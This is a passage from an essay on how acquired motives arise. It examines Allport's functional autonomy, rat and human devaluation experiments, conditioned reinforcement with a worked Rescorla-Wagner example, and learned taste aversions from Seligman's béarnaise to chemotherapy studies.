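Each test of this kind rules out only one reward, and a critic can always suggest another, but the critic has to name it. If the only reward left to suggest is that the banker enjoys being at sea, the critic has nearly conceded the argument. One can still ask, as with the grocer, whether the banker wants the sea or the pleasure of it, but in either case he no longer wants it for wages, quiet or company.

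Behaviourists had a related explanation that relied on hidden cues instead of hidden rewards. If an angler has often gone fishing on mild, sunny days in June, a thermometer or calendar back in the city may make him want to fish without his noticing why. Allport accepted that this can happen but thought the explanation relied too much on chance. A cue might explain why the angler thinks of fishing on a particular morning, but not why he then rearranges his week, overcomes obstacles and ignores other things he might do.

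Slow fading is harder to rule out. Extinction, the fading of a learned response, requires more than time. It happens when a person or animal repeatedly experiences the signal or action without the reward. The banker never goes to sea, so he never experiences it without wages, and his longing has had no chance to extinguish. It could last for thirty years on land and still disappear after a few unpaid voyages. The same is true of many phobias. Someone who avoids trains for decades never learns that most journeys are uneventful. Allport himself cites an experiment in which a conditioned fear was harder to remove after a 24-hour delay, and he endorses the advice that drivers should drive again immediately after an accident.

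Suppose the banker buys a boat and sails every weekend for five years without earning anything from it. If his longing came from an old association with wages and is merely slow to fade, it should weaken as the unpaid trips add up. If it is autonomous, it should hold steady, apart from the boredom that can set in with any pastime. To allow for boredom, we could compare him with people who took up sailing as a hobby and never earned money from it. If he loses interest no faster than they do, the lack of wages is not causing the decline.

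The workman has already been through something like this, because each careful job that earns him no more than a careless one is good work without its old reward. If his standards survive twenty years of that, slow fading becomes an implausible explanation, though someone who believes in it can always say the motive needs another ten years to fade. To make it a serious rival, they would have to say in advance how fast the motive should fade. Allport needed evidence from real workmen over many years, and he gave none.

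Allport also says that such motives can grow, as Mill said of the love of money, whereas a fading motive should not. Growth proves little in the sailor's case, since people often want a thing more after going without it for a long time. The miser is a better case because he always has his money, though his fears may be growing too.

### Two kinds of autonomy

Allport revised his theory in *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), partly in response to critics. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) take their definition of functional autonomy from this later version. An acquired motive is autonomous if its tensions (roughly, the wants the person feels) differ in kind from those of the motive it developed from. A miser who began saving because he feared poverty has an autonomous motive if he has lost that fear and now delights in watching the total rise, but not if he still saves out of the same fear.

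Allport also divided autonomy into two kinds. In perseverative autonomy, a process that one motive started keeps itself going, at least for a time. Connelly reports that Allport included the rat experiments in this kind, together with addiction, routine and the comfort of familiar things. Propriate autonomy covers a person's interests, sentiments and values. Allport named it after the "proprium", a term he preferred to "self" for the core of a person. He thought that these motives largely determine what a person perceives, remembers and thinks. His 1937 article had already described experiments in which people with strong artistic interests noticed and remembered more items about art in a newspaper.

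The division is an improvement, because a rat that takes the long path and a mother who stands by her son have little in common except persistence. But it also means that the animal experiments no longer support the claim Allport cared about most. He considered propriate autonomy far more important than the other kind, and the evidence for it is mainly everyday cases. The newspaper experiment shows that an interest affects what people notice, but not where the interest came from or whether it has become independent of an earlier motive.

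Allport also became more cautious. In 1937 he had offered neuroses as evidence for his principle, but in 1961 he listed some neuroses among the motives that are not autonomous, along with habits, reflexes, bodily drives and infantile fixations. He admitted that one cannot always tell whether a motive is rooted in a drive, a fixation or adult life, and that motives may be autonomous to different degrees. As a rough guide, he asked how far a motive leads a person to seek new goals. By that test, the motive of a businessman who becomes absorbed in the problems of his trade looks autonomous, but the miser's is doubtful because he only wants more of what he always wanted.

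Allport never gave a satisfactory account of how a motive becomes autonomous, and Connelly describes him as having great difficulty with the question. Allport attributed autonomy to the purposive nature of human beings and said that a clearer understanding would have to wait for more knowledge of the nervous system. But people's purposive nature does not explain why one ex-sailor longs for the sea and another never wants to see it again. Gay and Mill had at least proposed a process, association, that could succeed in one case and fail in another.

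Functional autonomy has lasted better as a view of human personality than as an explanation of particular motives. A McGraw Hill textbook outline calls it Allport's most distinctive and controversial concept. In *Gordon W. Allport*, Höger treats it as one of the ideas Allport shared with humanistic psychology, a movement that emphasises personal growth, and particularly with its person-centred approach to therapy. Some recent research on motivation is more critical of ideas of this kind. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) object to how psychologists use high-level motives to explain what initiates behaviour, and urge them to "unpack the black box".

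Their objection applies to Allport's sailor. Saying that he sails because he has an autonomous motive to sail denies that he does it for wages but doesn't explain why he does it. To explain that, we would need to know what he learned at sea, what he now expects from it, and whether his longing changes when those expectations do. Allport could only guess at what the sailor had learned, because the sailor may have been hypothetical, and if Allport did meet him, it was long after the wages had stopped.

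## Rats that work for a signal after its food is spoiled

Unlike Allport's sailor, a laboratory rat is taught by an experimenter, who decides what it learns and for what reward, and can later make that reward worthless. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used this control to test whether an animal keeps pursuing something after its reason for doing so has gone.

### The devaluation test

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets seems to be pressing in order to get them. But it would look much the same if the sight of the lever simply set off the movement. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson designed the *devaluation test* to tell the difference. According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, it has three stages:

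1. The rat learns to press the lever for pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets worthless to the rat. One way is to let it eat as many as it wants. Another is to give it pellets together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

The lever must deliver no pellets in the third stage because a rat that pressed it and got a disgusting pellet would learn directly not to press. Without pellets, the rat can act only on two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. If it presses less than a rat that still likes the pellets, it must have combined those facts, so it was pressing to get food.

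As far as the rat knows, the link between lever and pellet still holds, but the pellet's value has changed. A derived preference depends on both the link and the value, so it should disappear if either is lost.

If the rat keeps pressing, it may want something about the lever for its own sake, or it may be pressing from habit, without any thought of what follows. An experiment has to rule out habit to show that an animal has come to value something that used to be only a sign of food.

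### A new lever and an old signal

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, ruled it out by spoiling the food before the rats learned to press. The rats first saw a visual cue that came before sugar water, and then had the sugar water together with lithium chloride. When they later got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, they pressed it to see the cue. Rigoli (2026) describes the experiment in *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people and animals acquire new ends.

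Psychologists call such a cue a conditioned reinforcer, meaning a signal that an animal will work for because of what used to follow it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable to these rats in itself. They could not have been repeating an old habit of pressing, since they learned to press only after the sugar water had made them ill, and they had no reason to press for sugar water they no longer wanted.

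*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reported the same result with flavoured sugar pellets. The experimenters trained 11 rats to associate a cue with the pellets. They then gave some of the rats lithium chloride straight after a meal of pellets, until those rats refused to eat the pellets. The others got the pellets and the lithium chloride on different days. The experimenters then removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. One produced the food cue for a second, on average at every other response, and the other produced a control cue. The rats worked more for the food cue, and those that refused the pellets worked about as hard as the rest. With so few animals the experiment could have missed a moderate drop, but a further group of healthy rats also showed no effect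 of spoiling the food.

The rest of their work complicates this result. A cue might attract a rat because it brings a particular food to mind, or because it has acquired a general value that doesn't depend on any particular food. Burke and colleagues created a cue of the first kind. A rat first learns that a light signals grape pellets. The experimenters then turn on the light together with a new sound, and follow them with banana pellets, which the rat likes equally well. Because the light already leads the rat to expect something just as good, it has no reason to attach extra value to the sound. But it wasn't expecting banana, so it learns to connect the sound with banana.

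Five rats worked as hard for a sound of this kind as for a fully trained cue. In a companion study, which the same laboratory published in full in 2008, healthy rats stopped working for the sound once the pellets had lost their value, so they had wanted it only as a means to the pellets. This result also makes it less likely that the rats in the earlier experiments kept working merely because they failed to connect the spoiled food with the test.

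An ordinary cue probably attracts a rat both by bringing a specific food to mind and by having general value, so Parkinson's finding doesn't mean that signals always become independent of the food. Spoiling the food should have removed the first attraction, yet rats worked just as hard for an ordinary cue. Perhaps either attraction is enough to produce full effort. The two seem to depend on partly different areas of the brain. Burke (2009), in *The associative basis of conditioned reinforcement*, found that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, impaired work for cues that brought a specific food to mind but not for cues with only general value.

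### A signal for a signal

In a 1980 experiment that Rigoli describes, the psychologist Robert Rescorla first taught animals that a light came before food. He then played a tone before the light, but gave no food. The animals began to respond to the tone as well, for example by salivating. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning.

Rescorla then made the food worthless. The animals stopped responding to the light, which had come directly before the food, but kept responding to the tone, which had come only before the light. A likely explanation is that the light reminded them of the food, so their response to the light changed when the food did. The tone had never occurred with food and probably didn't remind them of it. Instead, they had connected the tone with the excitement that the light produced at the time, and spoiling the food later didn't change that connection.

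Fear can work the same way. In experiments by Rizley and Rescorla, rats learned that one signal came before an electric shock, and then that a second signal came before the first. The experimenters then presented the first signal without shocks until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the second.

The light in Rescorla's experiment lost its effect when the food lost its value, but the cue in Parkinson's kept its effect. Rescorla measured a response that prepares an animal for food, whereas Parkinson measured whether rats would work to see a cue. Rigoli infers that an animal values a first-order signal partly as a means to food and partly for itself, but a second-order signal only for itself.

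The evidence does not establish the second half of that inference. A dog that salivates at a bell may not want to hear it. To show that animals value the tone, an experimenter would have to spoil the food and then test whether the animals would press a lever to hear the tone. Rigoli acknowledges that researchers have not yet done this.

### Stored and recalculated values

In 1972, Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a simple rule that helps explain how a signal can keep its value after the food has lost its own:

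V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

Here V(t) is the value the animal has stored for the cue when the cue appears for the *t*th time, and R(t) is the value of whatever follows. The prediction error, R(t) − V(t), is how much better or worse the outcome was than the animal expected from the cue. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the way the stored value moves towards R(t) each time.

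Suppose the food is worth 10, the learning rate is 0.2 and the cue's value starts at 0. After the first pairing, the cue's value is 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2. After the second, it is 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6. The steps get smaller as the value approaches 10. If the food stops coming after ten pairings, the value falls by a fifth each time the cue appears without food.

| Meeting with the cue | What follows it | Stored value afterwards |
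|---|---|---|
| 1st | Food | 2.0 |
| 2nd | Food | 3.6 |
| 3rd | Food | 4.9 |
| 10th | Food | 8.9 |
| 11th | Nothing | 7.1 |
| 12th | Nothing | 5.7 |
| 15th | Nothing | 2.9 |

The value changes only when the animal meets the cue. If the animal never meets the cue again after the tenth pairing, the stored value stays at 8.9, no matter how much time passes or what happens to the food.

An animal could instead work out the cue's value afresh from what it expects to follow. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield describe this planning as a search through a tree of possible future actions and states. Suppose illness has changed the food's value from 10 to −5. An animal that recalculates, and believes the cue always leads to food, will immediately value the cue at −5. An animal that relies on the stored value will still value it at 8.9. Each time it then meets the cue followed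 by the spoiled food, the stored value will fall, first to 6.1, then to 3.9, 2.1 and 0.7, and it will drop below zero only at the fifth meeting.

Researchers call the first method model-based, because it uses a model of what leads to what, and the second model-free. Experimenters have to spoil the food because the two methods give similar answers while it is good, 10 and 8.9, which makes it hard to tell which one an animal is using.

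The worked example shows how a stored value could survive, but nobody fitted it to the data from Parkinson's experiment on rats. Rigoli points out that most models of this kind don't separate the stored part of a cue's value from the recalculated part, and that researchers have rarely tested these models on animals that work for cues.

### Food on a full stomach

An animal that recalculates still has to know how much it wants the food. In an experiment by Bernard Balleine (1992), which Rigoli also describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Some then ate until they were full. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when pressing brought nothing, but stopped after a few trials when it brought food again.

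Rigoli's explanation is that these rats had eaten this food only when they were hungry. They had learned that it was good, and they had to taste it on a full stomach to learn that it wasn't always good. On this account, even the value of food, which a rat wants for its own sake, is partly a stored evaluation.

Experiments with thirsty rats make it less likely that Balleine's result was due to habit. Rats that had learned to work for a sweet drink while slightly thirsty worked harder when very thirsty only if they had already tasted the drink in that state. When two actions produced different drinks, rats shifted towards the action whose drink they had tasted while very thirsty. A general habit of responding would not have favoured one drink over the other.

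Other behaviour adjusts faster. Juechems and Summerfield report that the rate at which animals approach food changes immediately with hunger, whatever their earlier training. A full rat may therefore be slow to approach its food but still press the lever for it as often as before. They also complain that researchers studying devaluation have mostly examined how animals learn what leads to what, and have said little about how a food loses its value.

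### Habits in rats and people

Adams and Dickinson's best-known discovery was that the result of the devaluation test depends on how long the rats have trained. Moderately trained rats press less for a spoiled food than for one they still like, but extensively trained rats keep pressing for the spoiled food. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually strengthens a habit, in which the sight of the lever directly triggers the press.

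This persistence doesn't show that the animals have come to want anything new, and the same is true of the rats in Allport's article that kept to the long path. Persistence also depends on the type of training. De Wit and colleagues note that habits form more readily when rewards become available after a period of time than when they depend on the number of presses, and that rats that can choose between two actions can remain purposeful even after extensive training.

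Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, reported the same effect of training in people. Participants in a brain scanner pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and Fritos, a corn snack, with a different abstract image to signal each. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. The one-day group cut back on pressing for that snack, but the three-day group tended to keep pressing. The groups had only 16 and 15 members.

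De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce an effect of this kind, and the last two attempts followed the original procedure closely.

| Attempt | People | Task | Amounts of training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Press pedals to avoid electric shocks | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | 72 | Press pedals to avoid unpleasant noises | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | 43 | Press keys to win pictures of coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
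| 3A | 64 | Press buttons for M&Ms and Fritos | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average |
| 3B | 51 | Press buttons for M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses on average |

In every attempt, people responded less for whatever had lost its value, and extra training did not reliably change this. In the first, after the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, people's responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, while their responses to the signal for the other wrist fell by 2 per cent. In the experiment with noises, people with 48 trials adjusted somewhat less well than people with four, but those with 96 trials did no worse than either group. The results of each of the last three attempts were about four times as likely if extra training made no difference as if it did.

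De Wit and colleagues suggest several reasons why they may have missed a real effect. The noise and stress of a scanner might have made Tricomi's participants rely more on habit. The people in the two repeat studies also heard every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. In the original study, the three-day group heard this only on the first day, while the one-day group heard it on the day of the test. The original result could therefore have had more to do with a recent reminder than with the amount of practice. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. One diary study found that people took an average of 66 days to form one, ranging from 18 to 254.

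Later attempts have not produced a reliable effect either. In one, an exploratory analysis suggested that people with little stress became more habitual with training, while people under more stress were habitual after only moderate practice. Luque and colleagues (2020) may have found a subtler sign of habit. Over several days of training, their participants became slower to respond correctly to signals for a reward that had lost its value, as if they had to hold back the old response first.

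People clearly do have habits outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. The failures leave it unclear whether a few days of repetition in a laboratory can make people ignore what an action leads to. The failures also concern actions people had already learned, whereas the rats in Parkinson's study were learning a new one.

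Experiments on how signals influence choice give a closer human comparison. In one, people could press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms. When they saw a signal they had learned to associate with popcorn, they pressed the popcorn key more. Signals can have this effect even after the food has lost its appeal and after very little training, though the same people choose that food less without the signals. But the participants weren't working to see the signal, so we can't conclude that they valued it.

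### Extinction and return

In extinction, unlike devaluation, the reward keeps its value but stops coming. Rigoli reports that animals gradually stop working for a conditioned reinforcer that keeps appearing without food. So Parkinson's result doesn't mean that the rats would have kept pressing forever.

In the Rescorla-Wagner example, extinction reduces the stored value from 8.9 to 2.9 over five unrewarded meetings with the signal, and after that only another reward could raise it. In real animals, a response that has disappeared can return without another reward. This can happen when the animal meets the signal in a different experimental chamber, or after a period without the signal, even in the same chamber. For example, rats that have stopped avoiding a sweet taste that once made them ill may begin to avoid it again after a break.

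This suggests that extinction doesn't erase the original evaluation. The animal also learns that the signal brings nothing here and now, and when the place or time changes, the older learning can guide its behavior again. Rigoli thinks this may be why some fears are hard to get rid of, and that the value animals have learned to place on signals might recover in the same way, but researchers have not yet established this.

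If Allport's banker lost interest in sailing after a few unpaid voyages, that would not show that the old association was gone. If his longing came back every spring, the association might still be there. To find out how far it had faded, we would have to test it in more than one place and again after a long break.

### How a stored value might become an end

Rigoli uses these experiments to explain where ends come from. In many theories of decision-making, an agent relies on beliefs about what leads to what, such as that opening the fridge will probably lead to a chocolate bar, and on a *reward function*, which gives every outcome a number for how good or bad it is in itself. The chocolate might get 10 and opening the fridge 0, because people open the fridge only for what is inside.

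Most such theories take the reward function as given, usually by evolution. Rigoli argues that agents also learn part of it. A signal first acquires a stored value because good things follow it. When the agent later makes a decision, that value enters the reward function, and the agent treats the signal as an end in itself. On this account, the rats in Parkinson's experiment first valued the cue because food followed it and later came to value it for its own sake.

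Someone might object that a stored value can't be part of the reward function because it is by definition an estimate of future reward. Rigoli considers this too strict, because anyone who accepts that agents can learn new ends has to allow some learned value into the reward function. That is a reasonable answer to an objection about definitions, but Parkinson's result can also be explained without the second step. When a press produces a cue with a high stored value, the surprise could strengthen the pressing directly, as food would. The rat would then acquire a habit of pressing without ever aiming at the cue.

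An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by applying the devaluation test to the cue. Rats would first learn that a light and a tone each came before food, then learn to press one lever for the light and another for the tone. Away from the levers, the experimenter would present the light without food until it lost its value. The rats would then choose between the levers, with neither producing anything. If they preferred the lever for the tone, they had been pressing to get the signals. If they pressed both equally, habit would be the better explanation. Without such a result, Parkinson's experiment is good evidence that a cue can keep its power to reward behaviour after the food is spoiled, but weaker evidence that the rat has acquired a new end.

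Rigoli also points out that nobody knows whether a cue becomes more resistant to devaluation with longer training, as lever-pressing does. Rigoli adds that it is unclear how the process could apply to something abstract, such as being humble, because experimenters have studied it with lights and sounds.

The account fits money only loosely. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought money is especially attractive because it has come before many different rewards, but experiments have given this idea modest support at best. Rigoli suggests that money becomes more valuable to someone who has used it successfully in many different settings. That would fit the retired grocer, who has found money useful nearly everywhere, but the idea still needs a systematic test.

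Rigoli also suggests that this kind of learning may have evolved because it saves planning, like the shortcuts Yudkowsky describes. That would explain why animals learn this way, but it wouldn't show whether a particular rat wants the cue for its own sake.

### Wanting what others seem to want

Rigoli proposes that people can also acquire an end by adopting it from someone else, in which case it need never have been a means to anything for them. This is hard to show, because a person who copies someone else's choice may only have learned that the choice is useful. In a study by Najar and colleagues (2020), for instance, people were influenced by another person's choices between two images that could win money. They may have come to like the chosen image more, or just thought it was more likely to pay.

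Some evidence points the other way. Aarts and colleagues (2004) had people read about someone who was trying to earn money. Readers who already cared about money then pursued it more, but the others did not. The story seems to have activated a goal that some readers already had, without giving it to the rest.

Rigoli finds the best evidence in a study by Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) of children aged three to five. At first the children did no better at a task when each correct answer earned them a plastic disc. They then watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children were doing to earn them. Afterwards, earning discs improved their performance. The children had never experienced any connection between the discs and another reward, so Rigoli concludes that they had come to value the discs as an end.

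That conclusion is premature, because a child who sees other children collecting discs may well suppose that discs are good for something, or may want one so as not to be left out. In the first case, the preference would be derived from a belief in a link that never existed. The experimenter could test this by showing the children that the discs can't be exchanged for anything and seeing whether the children still work to get them. The experimenter could also give every child the same number of discs at the start, to rule out the fear of being left out.

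## Foods blamed for an illness they did not cause

One evening in 1966 the psychologist Martin Seligman ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise, an egg-thickened tarragon sauce that was one of his favourite foods. About six hours later he began to vomit. He then learned that a stomach flu was going around and knew that the sauce had not made him ill, but from then on it tasted foul to him. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that the aversion had lasted 13 years, while Salon (1999) reports that he could eat the sauce again after ten. Both figures can't be right, but on either one the aversion lasted at least a decade.

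The rats that worked for a signal after its food was spoiled had learned something true, because food had followed the signal. Seligman, by contrast, developed an aversion to sauce béarnaise although it had never made him ill, and knowing this did not remove the aversion.

### Why one meal can be enough

Seligman first thought his aversion was ordinary conditioning, but it differed in two ways. In most laboratory conditioning, learning is much harder if more than a few seconds pass between the signal and the outcome, yet he fell ill six hours after eating. He also came to dislike only the sauce, not the steak or the white plates.

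*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) partly explains why animals blame foods for illnesses the foods did not cause. Thirsty rats drank flavoured water while a light and a noise came on. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks to the feet. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats avoided the light and noise but not the taste. The taste can't simply have been easier to notice, because then the shocked rats would have avoided it too. Rats seem to readily connect tastes with illness, and sights and sounds with pain from outside the body.

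Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste and found the same pattern. Hungry rats that received shocks avoided pellets of a certain size, and rats that became ill avoided a certain taste.

This selectivity helps explain how learning can work over such a long delay. Seligman saw and heard many things in the six hours after dinner, but he probably tasted very few. If nausea attaches mainly to tastes, there was little besides the sauce for it to attach to. Experiments leave little doubt that the taste remains available for that long, though selectivity doesn't explain how. Lin, Arthurs and Reilly (2016), in *Conditioned taste aversions*, report that laboratory animals learn strong aversions with delays of one to six hours. Green and Rachlin, in *Learned taste aversions in rats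 as a function of delay*, gave rats a saccharin drink and then spun them on a turntable. The rats avoided saccharin even when the spinning began nine hours after the drink.

A single pairing is enough because this kind of learning is very fast, which we could represent in the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate close to 1. If an illness is worth −10, a learning rate of 0.2 would lower the value of a neutral sauce to only −2 after one illness, but a rate of 0.9 would lower it to −9. Fast learning is safer because an animal might not survive even one poisoning, whereas wrongly giving up a harmless food usually does it little harm. Lin and colleagues argue that the mechanism therefore errs on the side of caution, and that it connects a taste with a later illness whatever caused the illness. Rats learn aversions even if they are under anaesthetic throughout the illness, so the learning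 doesn't seem to require conscious judgement about the cause.

Seligman thought that the 13 years also counted against ordinary conditioning, which normally extinguishes easily. This is less convincing, because people rarely order a sauce they find foul, so his aversion, like the banker's longing for the sea, may have had little chance to extinguish. He doesn't say in his account how often he tried the sauce again.

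His experience was not unusual. Garb and Stunkard surveyed 696 people for *Taste Aversions in Man* (1974), and about 38 per cent remembered having had at least one aversion. They found that a single pairing of a food with illness could produce an aversion lasting many years. But the survey relied on people's memories and couldn't show whether the food had made them ill. To establish that, someone had to choose the food and know in advance what would cause the illness.

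### Ice cream before chemotherapy

The psychologist Ilene Bernstein saw that chemotherapy made such an experiment possible, because many of the drugs cause nausea and vomiting and patients receive them anyway. In her 1978 study of 41 children aged two to six, some ate an unusual ice cream called Mapletoff, flavoured with maple and black walnut, 15 to 60 minutes before treatment. Two to four weeks later, she offered the children a choice between eating the ice cream and playing with a toy.

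| Before treatment | Treatment | Chose the ice cream later |
|---|---|---|
| Mapletoff | Drugs that upset the stomach | 21% |
| No ice cream | Drugs that upset the stomach | 67% |
| Mapletoff | A drug that does not upset the stomach, or none | 73% |

The second group shows that the treatment alone didn't put children off ice cream, and the third shows that they hadn't just tired of Mapletoff. The ice cream lost its appeal only for children who had eaten it before becoming ill. Roitman (2022), in *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*, calls this the first study to establish a taste aversion in people by experiment. He also describes a follow-up in which the children could choose between Mapletoff and another unusual flavour, Hawaiian Delight. Those who had eaten Mapletoff before the nauseating drugs ate as much ice cream in total as the others, but they avoided Mapletoff,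 months after the only time they had eaten it before becoming ill.

*The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics* (Curtis, Tan and colleagues, 2024) rates the study's quality as low, partly because of its subject selection and lack of blinding. The study had only 41 children in three groups, so each percentage depends on a few children. Still, the difference between 21 per cent and about 70 per cent is large, and the animal experiments would lead us to expect it.

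Bernstein's 1982 study covered 84 patients aged 2 to 18 and looked at foods from their normal diet that they had eaten four or five hours before treatment. A week or more later, 62.5 per cent of those on nauseating drugs had gone off at least one of these foods, but so had 35.4 per cent of the comparison group. Children often change their minds about food, so only the 27-percentage-point difference can plausibly be attributed to the drugs. Curtis and colleagues also rate this study low.

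Neither study is good evidence about people who know that the food was harmless, since a three-year-old who vomits after eating strange ice cream may well blame the ice cream. Adults on chemotherapy are a better test, because they know to expect nausea from the drugs. Bernstein and Webster ran a similar experiment with adult patients in 1980, and Bernstein (1994) reports in *Development of food aversions during illness* that the results were similar. Bernstein says that such aversions "seem to defy cognition", since people acquire them while clearly aware that the food was not to blame.

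Adults' aversions can also last. Suka, Katsube and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and impact of food aversions among patients with cancer*, followed 243 adults in Tokyo who had recently started chemotherapy. Over a year, 56 of them (23 per cent) came to dislike and avoid particular foods, most often rice or bread, meat, and greasy dishes. The aversions typically began about six weeks into treatment, and none of these patients went back to the foods they avoided before the survey ended. But they were still having chemotherapy, so nausea may have continued to follow those foods.

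A researcher could ask patients before treatment how likely they thought the ice cream was to make them ill, then see whether those most confident that it was harmless went off it less. If they did, knowing that the food was not to blame would offer some protection against the aversion, even if not enough to prevent it.

### Sugar with a poison label

The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues put people off a food without making anyone ill. Their paper *Head versus heart* describes how participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a commercial packet into two clean bottles. The participants then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison". Although they had seen sugar go into both bottles, they were reluctant to eat from the one labelled as poison.

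A later study, *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* (Rozin, Markwith and Ross, 1990), found some reluctance even when the label truthfully read "not sodium cyanide" or "not poison". The word "poison" seems to be enough to put people off, even when the label negates it. The title refers to two old ideas about magical thinking: that things which resemble each other share their properties, and that a name is part of the thing it names.

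This differs from how Seligman came to dislike the sauce. The participants had no bad experience with the sugar, or presumably with cyanide, but they already had a strong feeling about the word, which spread to whatever it labeled. If they swapped the two labels, they would probably become reluctant to use the other bottle instead, whereas the sauce would taste just as foul to Seligman under another name.

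The studies also don't show that the sugar tasted worse or that the feeling was strong. When two bottles hold the same sugar, people lose nothing by avoiding one, so even slight unease could decide their choice. A better measure of the feeling's strength would be how much people would give up to avoid the labelled bottle. The results are more credible because participants admitted to a feeling they knew was silly, which people might be expected to hide.

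### Why correcting the belief doesn't help

A feeling like this can arise without a false belief. The adult patients knew about the drugs before they ate anything, and Rozin's participants attached the false labels themselves, so neither group was ever misled. In the patients, the taste and the nausea were enough to produce an aversion. New information about the cause doesn't undo the aversion, because it never depended on what they believed the cause was. Seligman's aversion might have outlasted a false belief, if he blamed the sauce for a few hours before learning otherwise.

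Some people with food allergies avoid a food only because they believe it will harm them. Bernstein describes a survey of people with food allergies by Pelchat and Rozin (1982). Those whose allergy gave them nausea disliked the taste of the food. Those who got hives or mouth sores avoided the food just as carefully, but liked the taste as much as ever and wished they could eat it. If a doctor told someone in the second group that they had never been allergic to prawns, they would probably start eating prawns again, but someone in the first group might believe the doctor and still find prawns disgusting.

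A false belief can sometimes create a reluctance by itself. Scientific American reports that psychologists at the University of California at Irvine gave volunteers a made-up summary of their eating history, which said that strawberry ice cream had once made them sick. After thinking about this supposed illness, up to 40 per cent said they were less willing to eat strawberry ice cream than before. They had never felt the nausea, so their reluctance ought to be easier to correct than Seligman's. The psychologists could test this by telling the volunteers the truth and offering them the ice cream a month later.

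### Is the aversion still derived?

If a friend asks Seligman why he won't have the béarnaise, he'll say that it tastes horrible, not that it would make him ill, which he doesn't believe. His choice of another sauce is a derived preference, since he makes it to avoid a horrible taste, and the béarnaise really does taste horrible to him now. If the friend asks why he minds a horrible taste, he has no further reason to give, so his dislike of the taste is an original preference, even though an illness caused it. Similarly, in Schroeder's theory, a small child comes to love its mother's presence because of earlier rewards, but doesn't love it for their sake.

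Animal experiments suggest that he really dislikes the taste and is not just wary of the sauce. In one kind of test that Lin and colleagues describe, experimenters film a rat's face while putting a liquid directly into its mouth, so the rat does not have to decide whether to drink. Rats normally respond to a sweet liquid with licking movements. After the liquid has come before an illness, they lick less and begin to gape, a movement related to retching. This is how they respond to something that tastes bad, and it is hard to explain as caution.

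A better objection is that the food may now cause nausea. In *An experimental analysis of classically conditioned nausea during cancer chemotherapy* (1992), Bovbjerg, Redd and colleagues gave breast cancer patients a particular drink before several chemotherapy infusions. When they later offered the drink in a place the patients did not associate with treatment, it made these patients feel more nauseous, while a control group had no such reaction. A patient who then refuses the drink because it makes her feel sick has a well-founded derived preference. The drink was harmless when she first had it, but because of her aversion she is now right to expect it to make her feel sick.

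To tell the two aversions apart, we could give her a drug that reliably prevents the nausea, and tell her that it does. If she then drinks happily, she was avoiding the nausea, but if she still grimaces, she dislikes the taste itself. Many people probably have both aversions. Neither aversion still rests on a false belief, if it ever did, so both differ from the desires based on false beliefs that David Hume and Richard Brandt discussed.

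### How to get rid of an aversion

Since explanations don't work, the obvious treatment is to eat the food repeatedly without becoming ill. This process, called extinction, weakens taste aversions in rats, though the aversions can return after a break. There is much less evidence about people. Suka and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some patients' aversions became less noticeable within a few months while others' persisted. If Salon's version is correct, Seligman eventually ate béarnaise again, but one man's recovery after ten years is weak evidence for any treatment. Most people with an aversion to one sauce have no reason to keep eating it just to lose the aversion.

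Psychologists have had more success with the nausea that patients come to feel before treatment begins. The review *Learned aversions to chemotherapy treatment* describes four methods as effective in reducing distress: hypnosis, muscle relaxation, biofeedback and systematic desensitisation, in which a patient stays relaxed while facing the feared situation in gradual steps. These methods might help a patient whose drink makes her feel sick, but their effect on distress is not evidence that they would make the drink taste good again.

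Prevention looks more promising. Several researchers have given patients an unfamiliar food within an hour before chemotherapy, as a scapegoat. Suka and colleagues report that the patients then developed an aversion to that food rather than to their usual diet. Bernstein's 1982 study supports this approach. Children on nauseating drugs no longer differed from the comparison group when they had eaten an unusual ice cream before treatment. The method relies on the same error that causes the problem, but the patient acquires an aversion to a harmless food that she never needs to eat again.

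The scapegoat food should be new to the patient because both rats and people learn aversions to unfamiliar foods more easily. Rats that have drunk a solution safely are harder to make averse to it later. But familiarity protects only partly. Béarnaise was an old favourite of Seligman's, and rice and bread, the foods that Suka's patients avoided most often, must have been among the most familiar things they ate.

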